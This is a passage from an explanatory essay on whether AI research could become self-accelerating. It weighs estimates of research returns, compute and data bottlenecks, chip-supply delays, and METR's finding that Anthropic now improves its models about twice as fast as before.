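Naam's range is therefore easy to reach without changing the model. As a description of the average since early 2025, it seems more realistic than a shortfall of 1.8 times, which relies on a productivity gain that Cunningham and colleagues don't believe. It is less useful as a forecast, because the effect of each extra point is probably rising and faster algorithmic progress would shrink the gap. Naam accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change the answer.

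Even an accurate figure for individual productivity could overstate what the field gains. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed. He thinks AI could make this worse if everyone uses the same few models and ends up with similar ideas, though he suspects it is too early to tell whether that will hurt AI companies.

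In November 2026 the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also concluded that an intelligence explosion was unlikely. According to Smith's summary of their work in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has cost more than the last, and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The rising cost is evidence of diminishing returns, but the history of chips shows that diminishing returns alone don't put r below 1.

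### Are there easy ideas that people missed?

Historical estimates of r mostly measure how hard research was for people, and it might be easier for AI. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI has advanced fastest. In both, a researcher can make progress by patiently trying many combinations of known ideas and checking which ones work. AI that does this well has solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks this skill is even more useful in AI research, because AI companies mainly want methods that work and don't need a new theory to explain them.

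His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Its central component, attention, was already known. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told Patel that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If there are many more overlooked combinations like this, AI could find them much faster than we would expect from the pace of human research.

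A stock of overlooked ideas would make progress faster at first, but progress could slow again once AI had used them up. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a "growth spurt" and give two reasons why one might end. Some methods are already close to their limit. If a program runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, for example, better code can at most double its speed. AI may also improve only some parts of the work. If two steps in training each use half the compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one, training becomes only about twice as efficient, and further work on that step achieves almost nothing. Patel's argument therefore supports a large initial speed-up more strongly than it supports a high r.

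### Why Ho and Whitfill want experiments

Ho and Whitfill think more analysis of the existing data will add little, because the data have several flaws. Counting papers on language models leaves out useful work in other fields. Transformers, for example, use "residual connections", an idea that owes much to computer vision. Measuring research effort by OpenAI's spending leaves out the academic research that the company builds on. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise r. The results of research are often known only as an average growth rate over several years. The data for computer chess are much better, because the ratings of chess programs show progress year by year, but chess may be a poor guide to language models.

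They also doubt that the standard model of research still works at the speeds of an intelligence explosion. Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers and their output grow by a few percent a year. In an explosion, the number of AI researchers could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The model puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it predicts almost instant progress if there are enough of them. But experiments take time, and some discoveries have to come before others. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which existing software limits what additional researchers can achieve at once, but it is harder to fit to data.

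Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and comparing how much progress they make. Random assignment would separate the effect of compute from the effect of hiring, which is hard to do with historical data because the same companies hired more people and bought more chips at the same time. They would also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and how much "software progress" comes from better data. The most informative tests might need a training run as large as those behind the leading models, which few organizations can afford.

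Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying the number of researchers as well, using AI researchers instead of human ones to reduce the cost. To measure how much research benefits from better AI, they propose a randomized trial that compares the productivity of researchers using more and less capable models. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The answers would still be opinions, but they would come from people who decide how to divide a research budget between staff and chips.

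## Could chips, data or unclear goals hold the loop back?

If an AI company automated its research, it would have far more researchers but the same number of chips. Many skeptics think progress would then stall, because testing ideas takes compute. Careful planning can save some compute, but as ideas get harder to find, each discovery needs more tests. Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), quantifies this objection and then argues against it.

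### What could unlimited researchers do with today's chips?

Economists have a standard formula for production that needs two inputs, known as the constant-elasticity formula:

Y = (α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labor, and each equals 1 today. α is the weight on compute, and ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much progress the other can produce.

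With equal weights, α is 0.5. If ρ is negative, L^ρ approaches zero as labor grows, so with compute fixed at 1, the pace can never exceed 0.5^(1/ρ). That ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace, if ρ is −0.2, but only twice today's pace if ρ is −1. If ρ is zero or higher, there is no ceiling.

| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
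| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |

Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings of roughly 2 to 100. Epoch AI used a value of about −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, to argue that a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. With a ceiling of 6, software could at first advance fast enough to make a decade of progress in under two years, but it would soon slow down, because once extra researchers stop helping, nothing makes up for the growing difficulty of the research.

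Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and concludes that compute would do little to slow the early stages of an explosion. The table supports this for a tenfold increase in labor. But with a thousandfold increase, progress is 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if it is 0, so the exact value starts to matter fairly early.

### What AI companies' budgets suggest

Evidence from manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI laboratories. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate using data from AI companies. They collected figures on staff, pay, compute and compute prices for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The data cover 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

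Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If a company then uses exactly twice as much compute per employee, it divides its budget between compute and labor as before, and the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is 1. If it uses more than twice as much, σ is above 1 and compute can readily replace labor. If it uses less, σ is below 1 and the two are complements. Since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), a σ of 1 corresponds to a ρ of zero.

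In Whitfill and Wu's first version, which simply counts compute, σ is 2.58. Halving the relative price of compute would lead a company to use six times as much of it per employee. On this estimate, compute puts no ceiling on progress.

Their second version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models. It divides research compute by training compute, so the number of possible experiments falls if models grow faster than the research budget. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers cannot make up for missing experiments at all.

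The two versions disagree because one uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of a large experiment. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if it could replace labor. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment of nearly that size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still shifted their spending toward compute, as they would if they had no substitute for those experiments.

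Neither result is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption especially weakens the second version, because it keeps the number of large experiments the same every year. The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments.

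The first version is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu changed their method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1 but too close to distinguish from it. With equal weights, 0.89 would imply a ceiling of about 300. The data are therefore consistent with almost the whole range of opinion.

### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Davidson's most direct reply is that researchers need experiments, and compute matters only because it lets them run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs in the formula double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of ρ.

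This reply fails if useful experiments have to be about as large as the best current models. Developers use each gain in efficiency to train more capable models, so experiments on models of comparable ability need just as much compute as before. Davidson answers that training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithms kept improving. That is good evidence against the extreme result in which researchers can't compensate at all for running fewer large experiments, but weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers was growing too.

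Forethought's note lists several ways a huge supply of skilled AI researchers could make progress with a fixed stock of chips. They could choose experiments better, stop failing ones early, run smaller ones and tune every part of the software. They could also pursue improvements that need few large experiments, such as better tools around an existing model. Progress could continue even if only one of these approaches remained available. Davidson therefore finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, but this is a judgment informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a skeptic could still believe in a low ceiling.

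Davidson has stronger reasons to distrust the estimates from manufacturing. They come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. When eight AI researchers were asked to guess how fast progress would be if every colleague were as good as the best one, their median answer was six times as fast. Economists also find values of ρ closer to zero over longer periods, perhaps because companies reorganize production around whatever is plentiful. Davidson suggests that AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks.

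### Algorithms that need scale

Some algorithms show their full value only in large training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments in which Gundlach and colleagues compared modern transformers with the LSTM, an older type of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in one of 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times.

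Most of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between network size and the amount of training data. So a field can appear to be making constant discoveries when it is mostly building larger models that get more out of a few old discoveries. If so, the usual estimates of r overstate how much research effort contributes, and a company with a fixed supply of chips would see much slower progress.

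Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model, in which ability equals training compute, T, multiplied by either T or the quality of the algorithms, A, whichever is smaller. If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, but improving A to 1,000 does not increase it further. Ability then rises only if the company gets more compute. Doubling T to 20 takes it to 400.

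The evidence for anything this extreme is weak. Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiments used about 10^18 operations, so the figure of 20,000 is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. AI also improved considerably in the year before Epoch AI's article without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that more easily than scale does. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because those were the runs they were planning. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI told to improve itself on fixed compute might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic researchers already do.

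Small tests may not reveal what will work at scale. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* considers whether the most important advances show their value only with a lot of compute. A commenter replying to the essay on LessWrong pointed out that researchers originally found the three largest advances it discusses, including the transformer, in experiments about ten million times smaller than today's leading training runs.

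But those three are the ideas that succeeded. A researcher who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has described many others that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Small experiments can produce promising ideas with little compute, and AI would produce many more. Large amounts of compute may be needed mainly to find out which ideas still work at large scale, so a method for predicting this from small runs would ease the bottleneck considerably.

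The two sides' estimates overlap. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who expects strong compute bottlenecks, puts the chance of software progress on that scale at about 15 percent.

### How quickly could more chips come?

In the constant-elasticity formula, the ceiling rises in proportion to compute. Ten times as many chips would raise the ceiling from 32 to 320, so the supply of chips matters as much as the value of ρ if the process lasts long enough.

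The supply of AI computing power is growing quickly. Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth was faster during the surge of 2023, and Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Newer systems also run AI models better than their raw speed suggests. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

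But even 2.5-fold growth a year is slow for a hard takeoff. A company that kept its share of the world's chips would have 8 percent more after a month, 58 percent more after half a year, and almost 16 times as many after three years. Compute is therefore close to fixed in a takeoff lasting months, but not in one lasting years. Companies also need the same chips for both research and serving customers, and Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

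Money could not remove the delay, because larger expansions need things that take longer to build. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long companies have to wait at each level of investment:

| What the company needs | Total compute investment | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
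| A very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year. Epoch AI expected investors to check the returns at each step before committing more, which would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from around 2030, on the existing trend, to around 2035. The slowdown is hard to see in spending so far. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, also by Josh You, puts OpenAI's growth at about threefold a year. But these averages could hide a recent change, and much of the money now goes to projects companies planned years ago.

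Waiting times can shorten or lengthen. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, while a typical project of that size takes up to two years. But local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-center projects in the first three months of 2026.

AI could also improve the chips or the way people make them. Better designs could help fairly soon because existing factories could produce many of them, though the new chips would still have to be made and installed. Expanding production would take longer, since equipment for a chip factory typically takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers then need time to install it and raise the share of chips that work. Robots and better planning might shorten these delays, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that nobody can speed up physical manufacturing arbitrarily, and that this limit will dampen self-improvement.

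These slower loops could still keep an acceleration going. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops add up. If the software loop had 60% of the strength needed to sustain itself and the loops through revenue and chips together had 50%, progress would accelerate. But the acceleration would depend partly on data centers and factories, so a takeoff by this route seems more likely to take years than weeks.

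### Would the supply of data run out?

If better data is behind much of AI's recent progress, a company with brilliant algorithm designers might still run short of training data. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study that Patel commissioned with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. The study compared public training text and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did.

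Patel nevertheless thinks this favors rapid self-improvement, because most of the improvement in the data came from better methods for filtering text and for generating synthetic text with AI. Developing these methods is a job for machine-learning researchers, so an AI that could do machine-learning research could do it too. But the study covers only public data and the first stage of training, and developers may be able to gain from filtering only once. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be easier to keep adding practice problems for later training, partly because AI can help write them.

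Training a small model to imitate a larger one can reproduce most of the larger model's ability with far less compute. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97 percent of the ability of the model it imitated, with only 3 percent of the compute. But someone must first build the larger model, so this method does not by itself take AI beyond what the best model can do.

AI also can't generate every kind of data from what it already knows. A program can check thousands of pieces of code in a minute, but it takes months to find out whether a business plan worked or a treatment helped a patient. If broad ability depends on long experience of this kind, AI would have to wait for real-world results to get some of it.

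### Is "better AI" a goal that a machine can check?

AI has improved fastest on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. An AI that does AI research also needs a target, and "make the next model more intelligent" does not specify one. Cindy Wu objected to Patel that "climbing a metric involves defining it", and that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague aims into measurable ones without creating loopholes. *From AGI to ASI* similarly raises the possibility that self-improvement will stall because good feedback and evaluation cannot grow fast enough.

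Mathematics is Patel's main evidence that this limit matters less than people think. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2025 they were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They have since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. If AI research consists largely of well-defined problems, AI may not need those abilities to do that research either.

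Patel also proposes measures of general progress. The basic one is how well a model predicts text outside its training data, which developers already use to guide pretraining. Others include how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it solves. A more ambitious test would be whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

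These tests make Patel's case plausible, but they are hard to rely on. Predicting text well does not guarantee that a model can manage a long project, and a company that selected models for their skill at new games might get models that were good only at games. Using more tests makes it harder for a model to pass them all without the broader ability they are meant to measure, but each round of testing then takes more compute and time.

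Patel also argues that improvements in learning methods tend to spread. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at predicting text and producing images. Developers first refined reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, but the models became useful in many other fields. These examples show that work on a checkable task can lead to a general method, but not how often it does, because methods that helped with only one task are less famous.

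A clear goal doesn't guarantee steady progress either. In July 2026 METR published an experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model, where anyone can check the result by timing it. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents found the first improvements cheaply but almost stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent gain, and their returns fell much more slowly than the agents'. The agents' results came from a single run, and newer models might get further.

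*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models work that is unfamiliar to an AI and hard to check. In the model, people must still specify part of the work and inspect the results, so a task twice as large needs twice as much human effort. In one set of simulations, more capable agents cut that effort by more than half, but doubling the task still doubled it. The result depends on a fixed share of decisions remaining unfamiliar to the AI. Liang acknowledges that an AI that learned during the task could break this pattern, and so could an AI that pursued its own research goals.

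### Could research race ahead of everything else?

An AI might become very good at improving algorithms while remaining mediocre at most other work. Patel accepts that today's systems are uneven and says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot replace a video editor. He expects better learning methods to close the gap. He argues that if AI researchers made as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, the resulting systems would be much more capable in general, even if they had started with narrow skills.

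In their model, Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capability AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad capability it needs for economically valuable work in general. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research, so the loop could speed up without an equal acceleration in medicine, management or the wider economy.

Algorithmic efficiency accelerates if the growth exponent m is above 1. For broad capability to accelerate too, m + s must be above 1, where s describes how the benefit of each further percentage gain in efficiency changes as efficiency rises. If the benefit stays the same, s is zero and the two conditions are identical; if it shrinks, s is negative.

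If m is 1.1 and s is −0.2, then by the time efficiency has risen a thousandfold, it is growing twice as fast as it was at the start, but broad capability is growing only half as fast as it was. Someone who measured only algorithmic progress would see the loop accelerating, while people outside the laboratory would see AI's improvement slowing down.

Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. Programming, mathematics and parts of chemistry could then advance rapidly while less orderly fields progress slowly. That would not complete a takeoff, because superintelligence requires broad ability.

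The gap might also close suddenly. Cunningham and colleagues describe an AI that, while trying only to raise its scores on technical tests, discovers how to learn from very few examples and update itself as it works. AI could then learn many of the skills it lacked on the job.

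## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI is probably the main reason. METR saw more of an AI company's internal records than outside researchers usually do, but readers can't check most of its evidence.

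### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From mid-August to late October 2026, a small METR team studied Anthropic from the inside, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try those models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

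Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team was not unanimous, and METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

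The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of question difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also seems to have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make its later progress look faster by comparison.

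In April, Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend, and Todd thought this was probably a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), accepts that the public models alone could still support that view. But newer unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, which would be unlikely if progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace.

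All these scores come from tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR warns that the acceleration may not extend to messier work, where AI has generally improved less. It also warns that Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of the tests.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other AI developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Publishing the missing evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says much of it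 had several plausible interpretations.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against the view that a chip shortage would stop the process almost at once, but it doesn't show what would happen if a company had a thousand times as much research labor. The redactions matter most for this finding, because readers can't tell which bottlenecks METR examined or how closely.

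Anthropic had also been more cautious in public than in private. In the public version of its August risk report, it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

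### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the increase in pace. If so, and if the pace doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times its old level without AI. METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. METR also thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

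In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. AI could not yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, although staff described "signs of life" there. So METR observed AI making human researchers faster, an earlier stage than replacing them.

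METR confidently ruled out one rival explanation, that Anthropic had simply begun to increase its training compute faster. But compute for experiments may explain part of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

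software progress = labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

AI would have to make researchers about seven times as fast to triple the pace of software progress without more research compute. If the company also tripled its research compute, AI would have to make them only three times as fast. After accounting for Anthropic's extra research compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the company's acceleration to AI.

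This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, since experiments and final training runs are different uses of chips. The dispute is partly about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was indirectly responsible for both causes. The distinction still matters for a hard takeoff, because software can speed up researchers in an afternoon, while a new data center may take years.

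### Why researchers can feel twelve times faster

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, on average. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, it would not mean that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times as fast.

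Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how large a speed-up of researchers would be needed to double the overall pace. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The calculation has three steps:

1. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to supply half of it and only algorithms speed up, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double, since (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about the overall speed-up and AI's share of it.
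2. Algorithmic progress depends on labor and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, the pace rises with the square root of labor. Researchers must therefore become 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. After several months, Cotra thinks the necessary speed-up might be about 10.

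Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is more useful than having ten times as many colleagues. The result is close to the staff's 12, but both numbers are rough. Cotra's second step assumes that labor can replace compute fairly easily. With ρ at −0.4, a value that skeptics of a software explosion have used, labor would have to speed up 22-fold to triple algorithmic progress. If research compute also grew faster than before, as Tadepalli suspects, a much smaller speed-up of labor would be enough.

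There is good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. In a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The trial tested older tools. Newer data from METR (2026) suggested that AI had begun to speed programmers up, but a fair comparison was difficult because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The LessWrong commenter wunan cited the 2025 result as a reason to doubt Anthropic's report that its heaviest users of AI felt about twice as productive.

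Such surveys can also mislead when a company uses them to argue that its AI is not very capable. Anthropic cited a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence.

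Counts of finished work don't rely on self-assessment, but they have other problems. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Anthropic has also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research work in August 2026, up from about 1 percent earlier. Todd's extrapolation of the company's internal data, quoted by Mowshowitz, has Claude leading most of the research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the share of work that AI leads can rise much faster than the pace of progress if people hand over the routine projects first.

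Outside estimates for early 2026 were much lower than the staff's figures. *My picture of the present in AI*, published just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times a few months later. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. METR's estimate is well above that range.

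### Better models on the same research task

Cunningham and colleagues proposed a randomized trial comparing researchers who use more and less capable models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot of this kind. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

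This avoids the main weakness of the 2025 design, because nobody has to work without AI. It also measures how much one generation of models adds to the last, which is what matters for a feedback loop. A gain of this size across all AI research would meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of about 15 percent per index point only if the two models were no more than about four points apart. But the pilot used a single task, making a program run faster, which is unusually easy to measure.

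### A trend that bent before

Progress can also accelerate for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in the trend on four measures: the public Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on each measure and checked how well each predicted the later results. The curves included a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date.

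Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit them best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models brought an immediate jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting developers have not concentrated on. There was also only about a year of earlier data to compare with.

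The switch to reasoning models began in 2024, before AI was doing much AI research. A new method can therefore double or triple the pace of progress and leave it steady at the higher level. But Epoch AI's result doesn't rule out continued acceleration, because several accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well. The switch to reasoning models also doesn't easily explain METR's result, since METR's comparison period runs to October 2025 and already includes more than a year of progress after the switch began.

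### Will the speed-up compound?

Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Based on METR's report, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

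Cotra is more concerned about what happens if the acceleration compounds, in which case, Cotra writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that the feedback stays as strong as it seems to have been over the past year.

Cotra's own arithmetic gives a reason for doubt. If algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, doubling its pace again would mean speeding up researchers four times as much, from about 10x to 40x, even if new ideas don't get harder to find. More compute for experiments would reduce that figure, but it takes time to build. Some of the gains from AI may also be one-time gains, since a team that stops writing its code by hand saves a great deal of time but can do so only once.

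In the model of research that Ord describes, a one-off speed-up would not last. Researchers working at twice the usual pace reach the harder ideas sooner, so progress slows unless the amount of research labor also grows faster than before. The table compares that outcome with two others. It gives the pace as a multiple of the old one, and the last column shows the total progress from October 2026 to October 2027, in years of progress at the old pace.

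| What happens to AI's help | Pace in October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stops growing | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| It grows just enough to offset harder ideas | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| It compounds | 2.0 | 3.1 | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The first row assumes an old pace of one e-fold a year and sets β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, at 0.5. The last row assumes that the pace doubles with every two years' worth of progress, as it seems to have done over the past year. This assumption favors the compounding view, since METR thinks that other factors helped start the acceleration. Even then, 3.4 years' worth of progress might not be enough for superintelligence.

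By April 2027 the three cases would have produced totals of about 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, which are too close together to tell apart using the index. By October the compounding case would be distinguishable, because 3.4 is above METR's current interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the other two cases would both still be inside it.

A better approach would be to measure every few months how fast algorithmic efficiency grows for a given amount of research compute. If that growth kept speeding up while the number of human researchers rose at its usual rate, the feedback loop would be reinforcing itself. If it rose once and then leveled off or fell, AI would have made research faster without starting an intelligence explosion. METR's pilot could provide a second check if it covered more kinds of research, because compounding requires each new generation of models to add a large gain. The evidence so far supports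 a real acceleration, but a single year of it can't show a runaway loop, and Naam could still be right that the loop is several times too weak. Anthropic has estimates of its algorithmic progress, but it removed them, along with other evidence, from METR's report.

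## Why expect AGI to take decades or centuries?

If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it used to, AGI should come sooner. How soon still depends on how much more progress AGI requires, which many people have argued is a great deal.

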